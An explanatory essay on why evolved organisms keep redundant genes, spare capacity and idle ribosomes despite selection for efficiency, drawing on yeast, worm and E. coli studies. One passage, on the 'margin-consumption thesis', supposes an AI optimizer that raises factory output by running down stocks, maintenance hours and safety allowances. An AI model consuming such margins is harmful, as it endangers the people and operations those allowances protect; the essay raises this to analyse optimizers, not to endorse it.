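# Why evolved biological systems keep redundancy despite selection for efficiency, and what this implies for AI optimizers

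## The puzzle: selection penalises waste, yet organisms are full of spare parts

Biological redundancy means that an organism has two or more parts able to do the same job, so losing one has little or no effect under the conditions tested. For example, baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*), a single-celled fungus, has about 5,700 genes. Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005) report in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* that only about 1,100 are lethal when deleted singly. A later review, *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, gives similar figures of about 1,000 essential genes and about 5,000 that the cell can lose one at a time. Some of the 5,000 are simply unused in the medium tested, while others have a working substitute elsewhere in the cell.

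Redundancy is one form of slack, which means any unused capacity or margin. Animals carry organs larger than daily life requires, and some desert plants keep some seeds dormant in years when nearly every seed could have grown. According to *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, growing on glucose, devotes about 31% of its protein production to genes with no detectable benefit under those conditions. Correcting for redundancy lowers the figure to about 22%.

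Evolutionary theory gives two reasons to expect much less redundancy. A spare part uses energy, so competitors without it should leave more descendants. And a perfect backup makes no difference to the organism while the original works, so selection doesn't remove mutations that disable the backup. Kafri, Springer and Pilpel (2009), in *Genetic Redundancy*, remark that biologists rarely ask the obvious question, "why have two when one seems to be enough?"

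### Selection, mutation and drift

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, often a copying error. Most mutations that affect how well a gene works make it worse, just as randomly changing letters rarely improves a sentence. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants become more or less common because of their effects on survival and reproduction. Biologists measure these effects as fitness, the rate at which a type of organism leaves descendants relative to its competitors. A variant whose carriers leave 1% more descendants per generation than the rest has a selection coefficient (*s*) of 0.01.

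Selection acts only on differences in fitness, and only in environments that the organisms encounter. A gene for surviving drought helps its carriers leave more descendants in a drought, but only lowers their fitness in wet years. Rare conditions still count, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose a gene lowers growth by 0.005% in every generation and raises it by 10% in hard ones. The two effects cancel if one generation in 2,000 is hard. A laboratory that grows yeast on sugar tests a single environment. If it records only whether a colony appears, its list of dispensable genes can include many that selection maintains in the wild.

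Chance also changes how common a gene variant is. This random change is called genetic drift, and it occurs because the individuals that reproduce are an imperfect sample of their generation. If five of ten cells have a harmless variant and the parents of the next ten are drawn at random, the variant's share will typically change by about 16 percentage points. In a population of a million with the same starting share, the typical change is about 0.05 points.

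Real populations fluctuate in number, and some members reproduce far more than others, so a head count understates drift. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, *N*e, which is the size of an idealised population, with equal chances of reproducing for all members, that would drift as much as the real one. It is generally far smaller than the head count. Selection can act on a variant only if its effect on fitness exceeds roughly 1/*N*e. *GTDrift* explains that variants with smaller effects behave as if they were neutral. This limit on selection is called the drift barrier.

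The barrier varies widely between organisms. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* gives the example of one useless extra letter of DNA, the smallest possible piece of waste. Making it takes a cell about 100 molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use for energy. Building a whole *E. coli* cell takes about 10 billion, so the handicap is about one part in 100 million. Bacteria with an effective population of about 100 million are just numerous enough for selection to act on that. A yeast cell is about 100 times larger, so the same letter is a hundredth of the burden and selection can do little about it.

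### What a spare gene costs

A whole gene is a heavier load than a letter, mostly because the cell goes on making protein from it. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, describe two ways in which the cell can pay. It can gather the extra resources, which lengthens the time it needs to divide, or it can take them from parts it already has, which then do their work less well. Either way the fitness of the modified cell, with its ancestor's set at 1, is

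fitness = 1 − *C* + *s*,

where *C* is the cost of the new part as a fraction of the cell's whole energy budget and *s* is whatever benefit the part brings. For a pure spare *s* is zero and only the cost remains.

Schavemaker and Lynch cite an estimate that a second copy of a yeast gene of median cost has a *C* of 4.68 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.005% of the budget. Microbes probably have effective populations above a million, which puts the drift barrier below one in a million, so even this small cost is nearly fifty times too large to escape selection. Selection would still act slowly, since a rare lineage carrying the extra copy would take about 15,000 generations to fall to half its original share of the population.

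Price and Arkin (2016), in *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins*, reach the same conclusion by a different method. In their models, doubling or halving a gene's output from its best level lowers fitness by at least 0.2 times the gene's share of the cell's protein. A microbial gene usually accounts for more than five parts per million of that protein, so the loss is at least one part in a million, and selection should oppose most duplications.

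Wagner (2007) and Price and Arkin agree about a full second copy of a gene but disagree about smaller changes in expression. In *Energy Costs Constrain the Evolution of Gene Expression*, Wagner concludes that selection opposes even small increases in yeast, whereas Price and Arkin predict that small changes are effectively neutral for most genes. They probably differ because Wagner counts only the energy used, while Price and Arkin also count the benefit of the product. Near the best expression level, the harm from using more energy and the benefit of more product nearly cancel.

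Schavemaker and Lynch report, however, that in larger organisms such as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, many genes impose a burden so small relative to genetic drift that a duplicate can spread without selection opposing it.

### Why a perfect backup should decay

Even if a second copy of a gene spreads without reducing fitness, mutation can still eliminate it. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, consider two identical genes, A and B, either of which can do the whole job. An organism with a broken B leaves as many descendants as one with both copies intact, because A still does the job. Selection therefore does not remove the broken versions, and mutation keeps producing more. If B mutates more often than A, B disappears. If the two mutate equally often, drift eventually silences one of them.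 Ronald Fisher had already pointed out in 1935 that this simplest form of redundancy is unstable. If maintaining the extra copy reduces fitness, it is lost even faster.

Many duplicate genes persist because they are no longer spares. *Models for the retention of duplicate genes and their biological underpinnings* (Assis, Conant and colleagues, 2024) reviews how this happens. One copy may acquire a new function, or each may lose a different part of the original function, so that the organism needs both. Sometimes extra copies help by making more of the same product. This seems to be why mammals have repeatedly duplicated the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. The puzzle that remains is why some pairs continue to overlap in function.

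Such a pair should not last. The review *Gene Duplication* estimates that decay becomes the most likely outcome after around 4 million years. It also cites an estimate that one gene in a hundred gains an established duplicate every million years, so any genome should contain some spare copies that have not yet decayed, perhaps six per hundred genes if both figures hold. Recent duplication could therefore explain some of the redundancy that experiments find, but it cannot explain the redundant pairs cited by Kafri and colleagues, which have kept their overlap for 80 to 100 million years. If half of all spare copies decayed every 4 million years, about one in a million would still be working after 80 million. This calculation is crude, since the decay time is an order-of-magnitude estimate and varies between lineages, but no plausible correction would close so wide a gap, so something must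 be preserving the old pairs.

### Four kinds of slack

Duplicate genes are the simplest case. The argument about decay applies more strongly to some kinds of spare capacity than to others, so we need to distinguish four kinds.

Redundancy in the strict sense is repetition. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with twin engines.

In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. Sails and oars, for example, can both move a boat, but each is useful where the other is not. Similarly, two chemical pathways that break down glucose can replace each other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell differ (Whitacre, 2010, *Degeneracy*). Because a degenerate part also has work of its own, selection can preserve it even in generations when no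 backup is needed.

Reserve is capacity beyond what present conditions require. A lift rated for ten people that usually carries two has reserve, even if there is no second lift. Reserve can come from the size or strength of a single part, so there may be no separate spare for a mutation to silence, but the organism still uses resources to build and run the extra capacity.

Bet-hedging is a strategy that gives up some average reproductive success in exchange for less variation between generations. A farmer who sows half the land with a hardy, low-yielding wheat does something similar. The strategy can succeed because population growth compounds. For example, a bold plant type might multiply by 4 in good years and 0.1 in bad ones, while a cautious rival multiplies by 2 and 0.8. The cautious type would look wasteful to someone who saw only the good years, and its average growth factor is lower,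 at 1.4 against 2.05. Yet over one good year and one bad year, it grows to 1.6 times its starting number, while the bold type shrinks to 0.4. Geometric-mean fitness predicts which type wins. It is the constant growth factor per generation that would produce the same long-run growth as the actual good and bad generations, and it is about 1.26 for the cautious type and 0.63 for the bold one.

### Three candidate explanations

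The benefits of redundancy may outweigh its burden when the environment varies. *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* (Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal, 2011) states a testable version of this hypothesis, in which highly variable environments require very robust systems and predictable ones should place little selective value on robustness. The variation can also be internal. Krakauer and Nowak compare a spare gene to the duplicate flight systems of an aircraft, which are useful because parts fail in service. If a gene sometimes fails during an organism's development, for reasons that its offspring do not inherit, a second copy protects the organism. Both copies can then persist if each mutates less often than the other fails.

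The same reasoning limits the number of copies. With *n* copies, the last one matters only when the other *n* − 1 have all failed, which happens with probability *d*ⁿ⁻¹ if each fails independently with probability *d*. Selection can maintain the last copy only if this probability exceeds *u*, the rate at which mutation destroys a copy, so *n* must be less than 1 + ln *u* / ln *d*. If *d* is one in a hundred and *u* is one in a million, selection can maintain at most three copies.

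Protection against mutation is a weaker benefit of redundancy. Wagner (1997), in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, argues that selection can favour redundancy indirectly, because individuals with redundant genes produce fewer offspring with harmful mutations. Krakauer and Nowak note that in Wagner's model redundancy increases only when populations are large and mutation rates are fairly high.

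Another explanation treats redundancy as a by-product. Selection may keep a gene for a job that only it performs, and its ability to cover for another gene persists as a side effect. In Krakauer and Nowak's models, this overlap can last indefinitely if mutations are less likely to destroy the backup ability than the gene it covers for. Kafri and colleagues suggest a different route, in which one gene represses its duplicate. When the first gene's protein happens to run low, the repression eases and the duplicate makes more, which keeps the total steady. This is useful every day because it dampens random fluctuations. Deleting the first gene also switches on the duplicate, so an experimenter sees a backup even though selection may never have favoured it for that role.

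The remaining explanation is that selection is too weak to remove the spare parts. This is plausible for parts that use few resources in organisms with small effective populations, such as the worm and the plant, but much less plausible for an entire spare gene in a microbe. Weak selection also explains only why useless copies accumulate. It doesn't protect them from mutation, and a gene that has kept working for 80 million years has had some protection.

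These explanations make different predictions, though more than one may apply to the same part. If spare capacity persists because it is useful in a varying environment, it should shrink in lineages whose environment stops varying. If it is a by-product of another function, it should last as long as that function does, whether or not the environment varies. If it persists because selection is too weak to remove it, it should be most common where populations are small and the parts reduce fitness only slightly.

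### The margin-consumption thesis

The question bears on artificial intelligence through a claim about optimizers, which are processes that search for whatever scores best on some objective. The margin-consumption thesis, which has a formal theorem behind it, is that a capable optimizer uses up every margin its objective does not protect. If spare capacity adds nothing to the score, the optimizer will turn it into something that does. On this view, an AI system whose only objective is to raise a factory's output would run down the stocks, maintenance hours and safety allowances.

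Biology looks like a counterexample to the thesis. Natural selection has favoured whatever leaves more descendants for more than three billion years. That objective has no separate term rewarding a backup gene or an oversized organ, yet organisms are full of both. How much this counts against the thesis depends on why the slack is there. If the slack helps enough in bad seasons to outweigh its burden in good ones, then the objective does protect it, because selection has operated in environments that include bad seasons. If the slack is a by-product, selection may have had no way to remove it without damaging something the organism needed. If selection is too weak to remove the slack, then it was not a capable optimizer for that purpose.

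## Yeast genes that can be deleted without visible harm

Most yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell, but only those with a working substitute are redundant. To distinguish them from genes that are unused in the medium tested, biologists need to know what each gene was doing before it was deleted.

### Most of the dispensable genes are idle

Blank and colleagues investigated why yeast can lose many of its metabolic genes without visible harm. Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and building material. They grew yeast on glucose in which one-fifth of the molecules contained a heavier form of carbon, then measured where the heavy atoms ended up in the cell's amino acids. Different routes through the network distribute the atoms differently, so the pattern shows how much material flows along each route. They combined these measurements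 with a computer model of 745 known reactions and found that 339 were active and 406 were idle. Deleting a gene for an idle reaction has no effect on a cell growing on glucose, and this was the main reason metabolic genes looked dispensable.

Biologists know the genes for 294 of the active reactions. The team tested whether 367 strains, each lacking one of these genes, could grow on glucose; 227 grew and 140 did not. Cells survived the loss of 92% of the genes that have a duplicate (180 of 196), but only 27% of those that don't (47 of 171).

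The team could also tell how the cell had coped in most of the 227 survivors. About 75% relied on a duplicate gene, and about 25% sent material through other reactions. For example, the gene *ZWF1* belongs to a pathway that makes sugar building blocks and NADPH, which cells need to build other molecules. Without *ZWF1*, the cell relies on degeneracy, making the sugars by running another part of the pathway backwards and making more of its NADPH with a different enzyme.

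Cells that survive a deletion can still be harmed by it. Losing the gene *FUM1* made cells take up glucose about half as fast, even though its enzyme normally handles very little material. Of the 38 mutants whose growth rates the team measured, far more grew poorly on glucose alone than in rich medium, a broth that supplies many of the molecules a cell would otherwise have to make.

### Genes that matter in other conditions

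If idle genes are useful in other environments, testing more environments should reveal it. In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) exposed the collection of deletion strains to chemicals and environmental stresses in 1,144 tests. About 80% of deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, but 97% measurably affected growth in at least one test. Much of yeast's tolerance is therefore apparent robustness, meaning tolerance of a part's loss that disappears once experimenters test every environment the organism normally meets.

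*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) later assembled 14,495 screens from 531 studies. Virtually every gene deletion had a strong effect in at least one screen, where "strong" means more than three standard deviations from the most typical mutant. But deleting the median gene had a strong effect in only 0.6% of screens.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. If the scores followed a bell curve, a deletion with no real effect would still pass the three-deviation threshold in about 0.27% of screens, so among thousands of screens nearly every gene would pass at least once by chance. The median rate is only about twice that. The environments were also mostly artificial. Researchers most often measured growth, and 96% of the conditions in which they did so involved a chemical compound. Wild yeast would never encounter many of these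 compounds. The screens show that few genes are useless everywhere, but they don't show how often each gene is useful in nature, which determines whether selection can keep it. A later section describes simulated metabolisms that evolve in changing media, which address that question more directly.

### Pairs that cover for each other

Duplicate genes are the best candidates for true redundancy, which can be tested by deleting both. If two genes do unrelated jobs, the effects of losing them should multiply. For example, if deleting either gene alone slows growth to 95% of the normal rate, deleting both should slow it to about 90%. If growth falls to 60% instead, each gene was partly compensating for the loss of the other.

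Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, used this comparison to measure the degree of redundancy:

*R* = (*E* − *O*) / (1 − *O*),

where *E* is the growth rate expected without both genes, *O* is the rate observed, and normal growth is 1. *R* is 0 if the genes are independent and 1 if they overlap completely. In the example it is about 0.76.

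The team tested 201 duplicate pairs in rich medium. For 69 of them (34%), cells grew significantly worse than expected without both genes, and in 49 of those cases the cells died. As a control, the team deleted 90 pairs of unrelated genes. None of these deletions was lethal, and only two made cells grow significantly worse than expected, about as many as chance would produce.

The overlap was often partial. The team could calculate *R* reliably for the 30 duplicate pairs whose joint loss slowed growth noticeably without stopping it. Half had values above 0.29, and about a quarter had values above 0.69. The overall figure of 34% is probably a little high, because the sample left out 32 pairs in which losing just one of the genes is fatal.

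Of these 201 pairs, 155 date from about 100 million years ago, when an ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its whole genome. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, studied a larger set of double deletions, leaving out genes for the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. They found backup in 39.5% of pairs from the genome duplication, 18.4% of pairs from smaller duplications, and about 7% of randomly matched pairs.

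The smaller duplications happened at different times, so they show how backup changes with age. Li and colleagues estimated each pair's age from mutations that don't alter the protein. Among the ten youngest pairs that still had backup, the backup was weaker in older pairs. By a rough count from their figures, about 160 of the old pairs had no detectable backup and about 30 still had some. The sample also excludes pairs that have lost a gene. Backup usually decays, as theory predicts, but a minority of pairs keep it for a very long time.

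Duplicate genes can also cover for each other in the worm *C. elegans*. Tischler, Lehner and colleagues tested 143 pairs of duplicates in *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2006). They silenced both genes in a pair by feeding worms a mix of two kinds of bacteria, each making double-stranded RNA that matched one of the genes. In 16 pairs (11%), silencing both genes did more harm than the effects of silencing each one alone predicted. The true share may be about twice as high, since the team estimated that the method detects only about half of the interactions that kill or sterilise the worm.

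Of those 16 pairs, 14 formed before *C. elegans* and a related worm, *C. briggsae*, separated 80 to 110 million years ago. Proteins in the redundant pairs were more similar than those in pairs without overlap, although the redundant pairs showed no sign of being younger, which suggests that selection has preserved the similarity. Redundancy was also about three times as common where the single matching yeast gene is essential (5 of 18 pairs, against 5 of 55), which makes sense if both worm genes still do the job of their common ancestor.

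### How an imbalance can preserve a backup

In 1997, Nowak, Boerlijst, Cooke and Maynard Smith modelled the conditions under which two genes with overlapping functions can both persist, and Krakauer and Nowak summarise these models. Mutation keeps breaking copies of a gene, so the gene survives in the population only if selection removes the broken copies equally fast.

If genes A and B do the same job equally well, a broken A harms only an organism whose B is also broken, and that organism's death removes one broken copy of each gene. Selection therefore acts equally strongly against broken copies of both genes. If one gene mutates more often than the other, selection cannot offset the difference, and that gene disappears.

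Suppose that A does the job slightly better but mutation breaks it more often. Organisms that rely on B alone are at a small disadvantage, so selection removes some broken copies of A even when B works. This can offset A's higher mutation rate, so that both genes persist. If B were both less effective and more fragile, it would disappear. The balance depends on sexual reproduction continually reshuffling the two genes, but yeast reproduces sexually only occasionally.

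Overlap can also persist as a by-product if B has an essential job of its own. Biologists call this a piggyback explanation. Many mutations that damage B ruin that job, so selection removes them whether or not A is working. Only mutations that destroy the backup ability and leave the rest of B intact can escape selection and accumulate, and these may be rare. For example, if an enzyme processes two similar molecules at the same site, almost any mutation that stops it processing one would also stop it processing the other.

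### What a backup is worth and what it costs

These models treat the second gene as free to maintain. Including its cost makes protection against mutation an implausible reason for keeping it.

Without a backup, an organism loses a fraction *u* of its offspring to mutations that break the original gene. A backup saves nearly all of them, so its benefit is about *u*. According to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, a yeast cell acquires about 0.0017 single-letter mutations in its functional DNA per generation. Dividing that by 5,700 genes gives a *u* of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. This estimate is rough because many single-letter changes leave a gene working, and larger changes, such as deletions, can also break genes.

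The same paper puts yeast's effective population size at about 10 million, so selection can act on fitness differences above roughly 10⁻⁷. Even a backup with no drawbacks would increase fitness by only about three times that limit.

Real genes burden the cell by an amount that depends on how much the cell uses them. To use a gene, the cell transcribes it, or copies it into RNA, and then builds protein from the RNA. The table compares four published estimates of this burden with the benefit of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The figure for silent DNA is derived from the estimate in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, and Schavemaker and Lynch cite the figure for a median gene. The two figures for transcription come from *Evidence against the energetic cost hypothesis for the short introns*, which counts only energy, and *Central dogma rates and the trade-off between precision and economy*,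 which estimates the effect on growth.

| What the cell adds | Cost as a fraction of fitness | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 letters of DNA that it never transcribes | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| Transcription of 1,000 letters in a highly expressed gene, energy only | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| A second copy of a gene of median cost, including its protein | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 160 |
| Transcription of a very active gene, effect on growth | about 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

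An ordinary second copy therefore lowers fitness over a hundred times more than its protection against mutation raises it. A copy that stayed switched off until the original failed would be a small enough burden, but mutation would still break it about as often as it breaks the original.

A backup gene can provide a much larger benefit by protecting against failures that offspring don't inherit, such as a chance shortage of a gene's product. If A fails in this way in one cell in 10,000, the benefit of a backup is 10⁻⁴, about twice the fitness lost by carrying a median gene. The benefit and the loss are equal at about one failure in 20,000 cells. Whether this explains why a particular pair persists depends on how often the original gene fails and how much harm the failure does.

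The mutation rate also helps explain why idle genes last. A switched-off gene barely reduces fitness, so it persists if selection under harsh conditions removes broken copies as fast as mutation makes them. If the gene raises growth by 10% in each generation when it is needed, it has to be needed in only about one generation in every few hundred thousand to persist. A gene could therefore be idle in nearly every laboratory test and still be under effective selection.

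Growth experiments can't detect such small benefits. In some of their analyses, Dean and colleagues set aside all growth rates above 98% of normal because measurement noise affected them too much. A gene that improved growth by 1% might look useless in such an experiment, even though its effect would be about 100,000 times larger than the smallest effect selection can act on.

### Why old pairs still overlap

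Since protection against mutation isn't enough to preserve a second gene, old pairs of duplicated genes must persist for other reasons. One is that the cell needs the output of both genes, which biologists call a dosage effect. Genes for the ribosome are the clearest case. Dean and colleagues found redundancy in 30 of 36 ribosomal pairs, but in only 39 of 165 other pairs. About half of the duplicated ribosomal genes are haploinsufficient, meaning that a cell with two sets of chromosomes is impaired if it loses one of its two copies. Only 1.2% of other duplicated genes are haploinsufficient.

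About 92% of the duplicated ribosomal genes come from the duplication of the whole genome, which also fits this explanation. A ribosome needs its proteins in matching amounts, so duplicating one gene alone would probably do harm. Duplicating the whole genome doubles every part together, and losing any single copy afterwards upsets the balance. The cell uses both copies in normal growth, although they look redundant because it can survive without one. The extra tRNA genes of *E. coli*, discussed in the next section, are a similar case.

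Dosage is a less convincing explanation for the other pairs, because so few of them are haploinsufficient. Their two genes may instead have divided the original gene's work between them, which biologists call subfunctionalization. A complete division would leave no overlap, but Krakauer and Nowak describe how an incomplete one can. Suppose the original gene had three switches, short stretches of DNA that turned it on in different circumstances. After duplication, one copy loses the second switch and the other loses the third. Each copy now has a switch that the other lacks, so selection preserves both. They still share the first switch, so either gene can do the job in the circumstances that trigger it.

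Nothing protects this shared switch in both copies, but it is short, so fewer mutations hit it. If the switch were 20 DNA letters long and the gene 1,000, and every letter mattered equally, mutations would hit the switch 50 times less often than the gene. The overlap would eventually be lost, but it would last much longer than a perfect backup.

Dean and colleagues also tested whether the duplicates had gained new functions. Deleting both copies did about as much harm as deleting one gene from a set of 305 unduplicated genes, which the team chose to resemble the ancestors of the pairs. If each copy had become an independent gene, the harm should have been closer to that of deleting two unrelated genes. In rich medium, then, a typical pair seems to do little more than the single gene it came from. The multi-condition screens make it plausible that new functions are important in other media.

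Protein structure may keep some of these pairs from fully dividing the work. Many proteins work by binding to another copy of themselves. When the gene for such a protein duplicates, the two new proteins can also bind to each other, using the same surfaces. A mutation that changes this surface on one protein then affects how it binds both to copies of itself and to its partner.

In *The role of structural pleiotropy and regulatory evolution*, Marchant, Cisneros and colleagues (2019) examined 462 pairs of yeast proteins. In 37% of the pairs, at least one protein still bound to itself and the two partners also bound to each other. When the team simulated the evolution of such proteins, selection for self-binding alone was enough to keep the partners binding to each other. Among real pairs, those whose partners still bound to each other tended to have more similar functions than pairs with equally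 similar sequences whose partners didn't. The results suggest that shared binding surfaces slow the divergence of function, and that the partners can escape this constraint if the cell makes them at different times or in different places.

Proteins that remain tied together in this way need not be good substitutes for each other. In *Single-cell imaging of protein dynamics of paralogs reveals sources of gene retention*, Dandage, Papkov and colleagues (2025) studied 82 pairs of paralogs, which are genes descended from the same duplication, in this case the genome duplication. They attached a fluorescent tag to each protein and photographed the cells before and after deleting its partner's gene. A protein that compensates for a lost partner should become more abundant or move to the part of the cell where the partner worked. One that depends on its partner should become scarcer or end up somewhere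 else.

About 20% of the proteins changed their distribution noticeably, and dependency was twice as common as compensation. Among ribosomal proteins, Rpl40b compensated for the loss of its partner by becoming more abundant, while Rps22a and Rps22b showed dependency, each becoming scarcer without the other. The two-to-one ratio may not hold for yeast duplicates in general, because the team had chosen pairs whose proteins normally occupy different parts of the cell. When the team measured abundance alone, increases and decreases were equally common.

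When one gene in a duplicate pair depends on the other, deleting one of them can do as much harm as deleting a gene that has no duplicate. Selection can then keep both genes, and any functions they still share, for tens of millions of years without ever having favoured either as a backup.

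## Idle ribosomes and extra gene copies in E. coli

Yeast keeps many of its duplicated ribosomal genes because it needs what both copies produce. *E. coli* is more puzzling because it builds ribosomes that it doesn't use. Ribosomes make all of a cell's proteins, including their own. When food is poor and growth is slow, up to 80% of *E. coli*'s ribosomes are idle. This reserve makes up about 7% of the cell's protein.

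### The growth law

Bacteria that grow faster need more ribosomes. Biologists describe growth by a rate, λ, such that a culture doubles every 0.69/λ hours. Across a wide range of foods, the ribosome content of *E. coli* rises in a nearly straight line with λ. Mori, Schink and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments*, write this "growth law" as

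φ_R = φ_R0 + λ/ν_R,

where φ_R is the share of the cell's protein in ribosomes and the proteins that assist them. The constant ν_R, about 6 per hour, measures how fast ribosomes work, so λ/ν_R is the share that would be enough if every ribosome worked at full speed. Real cells have more than this, and the excess, φ_R0, is about 7% of their protein at any growth rate.

For example, a culture that doubles every seven hours (λ = 0.1) needs about 1.7% of its protein in ribosomes but has about 8.7%, so roughly 80% of its ribosomes are spare. A culture that doubles every 17 minutes has the same excess, 7% of its protein, but that is only about one-seventh of its ribosomes.

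Dai, Zhu and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Reduction of translating ribosomes enables Escherichia coli to maintain elongation rates* that most ribosomes in slow-growing cells were idle, rather than all of them working slowly. They measured how fast ribosomes add amino acids to a growing protein. The rate was 16 to 17 per second in good food, and still more than nine per second in cells that took 20 hours to double. If every ribosome in the slow-growing cells had worked at that speed, the cells would have made protein much faster than they did.

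### A faster start and a lower top speed

Mori and colleagues modelled what the reserve is worth to a starving cell when food suddenly arrives. They assume that rich food supplies all the building blocks a cell needs, so that only the number of ribosomes limits its growth. The idle ribosomes start work at once, and the growth rate jumps from nearly zero to

λ_0 = ν_R·φ_R0,

which is about 0.43 per hour for the strain they studied. The cell then builds more ribosomes until it reaches its top growth rate, λ_max.

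The cell immediately gives ribosome-building the share of production that fast growth requires, so its ribosomes multiply at the rate λ_max from the start. Total protein production therefore begins at λ_0 times the cell's initial protein mass, *M*(0), and rises exponentially at the rate λ_max. Adding up this production over a feast of *T* hours gives

*M*(*T*)/*M*(0) = 1 + (λ_0/λ_max)(e^(λ_max·*T*) − 1).

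A larger reserve raises λ_0 but lowers λ_max. Ribosomes can make up at most about 48% of the cell's protein, because the cell needs other proteins too. In the model, the reserve contributes nothing to steady growth, so

λ_max = ν_R(0.48 − φ_R0) ≈ 2.9 − λ_0.

The reserve of idle ribosomes lowers the maximum growth rate by 15%, from about 2.9 to about 2.5 per hour. This burden is about 3,000 times that of a typical spare yeast gene. Weak selection can't explain the reserve, because selection acts strongly against a burden of that size.

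The table applies these formulas to three reserve sizes. Each entry is a strain's final mass divided by the final mass of the 7% strain, when both start from the same mass.

| Length of feast | 2% reserve | 7% reserve | 15% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.58 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 3 hours | 0.63 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 hours | 5.2 | 1 | 0.02 |

### The best reserve for a feast of a given length

For feasts longer than about an hour, the best reserve follows a simple rule. Suppose one cell has a reserve 1% larger than its rival's. It starts growing 1% faster, and because growth compounds, this keeps it about 1% ahead. But its top growth rate is lower by 1% of λ_0, which puts it behind by about λ_0·*T* per cent after *T* hours. The gain and the loss are equal when λ_0·*T* = 1, so the best reserve satisfies

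ν_R·φ_R0 ≈ 1/*T*.

The measured value of 0.43 per hour is therefore best for a feast of about 2.3 hours, or between 2 and 3 hours allowing for the approximation. For a ten-hour feast, the best value is 0.1 per hour, which corresponds to a reserve of about 1.7% of protein. The best reserve approaches zero as *T* grows, because the cell gets its head start only once, while the reserve slows its growth for as long as the food lasts.

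A reserve of this kind isn't bet-hedging, because it increases total growth even if every feast lasts exactly the same time.

### Ten upshifts and a match with the gut

Mori and colleagues tested the predicted jump in ten experiments. They grew *E. coli* on different foods, at rates from 0.06 to 0.91 per hour, then moved the cells to a rich broth, where growth eventually reached about 2.45 per hour. They used each growth curve to estimate the growth rate just after the move. The model predicts that this rate is proportional to the cell's ribosome content before the move, with a constant of 4.9 per hour determined from separate measurements.

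The results matched the prediction reasonably well, with a slight systematic deviation. The growth rate of cells growing on aspartate, the poorest food, jumped from 0.06 to about 0.52 per hour, close to the 0.43 that the simplest version of the model predicts.

These experiments support the mechanism, but all ten used the same strain, so they don't show that 7% is the best reserve. To test that, biologists would need to grow strains with different reserves in competition, through repeated cycles of abundant and scarce nutrients.

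The evidence that evolution tuned the reserve is that its measured size would be best for feasts of 2 to 3 hours, which is close to what *E. coli* experiences in the human large intestine. The flow of nutrients there peaks shortly after a meal and falls considerably within a few hours. Mori and colleagues call the match a coincidence that raises the possibility of adaptation, and it doesn't prove more than that.

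The match also depends on what the model assumes about the feast. Cells already growing when food arrives have more ribosomes, so their best reserve is smaller. If the food is less rich, cells take longer to build new ribosomes, so their best reserve is larger. The optimum is also broad, because in shifts from very poor to rich food, the measured reserve gives roughly 90% or more of the best possible growth for any feast of up to about 3.5 hours.

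Organisms that live in different ways keep similar reserves of ribosomes. In *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling*, Metzl-Raz, Kafri and colleagues (2017) found that baker's yeast keeps about 8% of its protein in idle ribosomes. Yeast doesn't depend on when a host eats, so the timing of a host's meals can't be the general explanation for reserves of this size.

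The model also leaves out survival between feasts. For *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020) grew the bacteria on various foods and then starved them. Cells that had grown quickly in rich broth died more than five times faster than cells that had grown slowly on the sugar mannose. If a larger reserve also improved survival by slowing growth, the best reserve would be larger than predicted from 1/*T*. But the researchers varied the growth rate mainly by changing the food, so the result may not apply to cells that grow slowly because they carry more idle ribosomes.

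### Other reasons for idle ribosomes

Some of the ribosomes that look idle may be working. Cells continually break down proteins and replace them, and a ribosome that makes replacements adds nothing to growth. Dai and colleagues assumed that this turnover was negligible. In *Protein degradation sets the fraction of active ribosomes at vanishing growth*, Calabrese, Grilli and colleagues (2022) include it. In the notation used above, their version of the growth law is

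λ = ν_R(φ_R − φ_idle) − η,

where φ_idle is the share of protein in idle ribosomes and η is the rate at which proteins break down.

Turnover could explain the whole excess only if proteins had an average half-life of about 3 to 5 hours, but measured breakdown times are roughly 10 to 100 hours. The earlier calculation implied that no ribosomes are still working as growth approaches zero. Calabrese and colleagues estimate that about 20% are, which still leaves about 80% idle.

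The idle ribosomes may also be partly a by-product of keeping enough transfer RNAs (tRNAs) to make proteins quickly during a famine. These small molecules bring amino acids to the ribosomes. *E. coli* makes tRNAs and ribosomes in roughly fixed proportions, so a cell with very few ribosomes would also have few tRNAs, and each ribosome would wait longer for the next amino acid. Dai and colleagues argue that a starving cell keeps its working ribosomes fast by limiting how many are active. At nine amino acids per second, a ribosome makes a typical protein of 300 amino acids in about half a minute.

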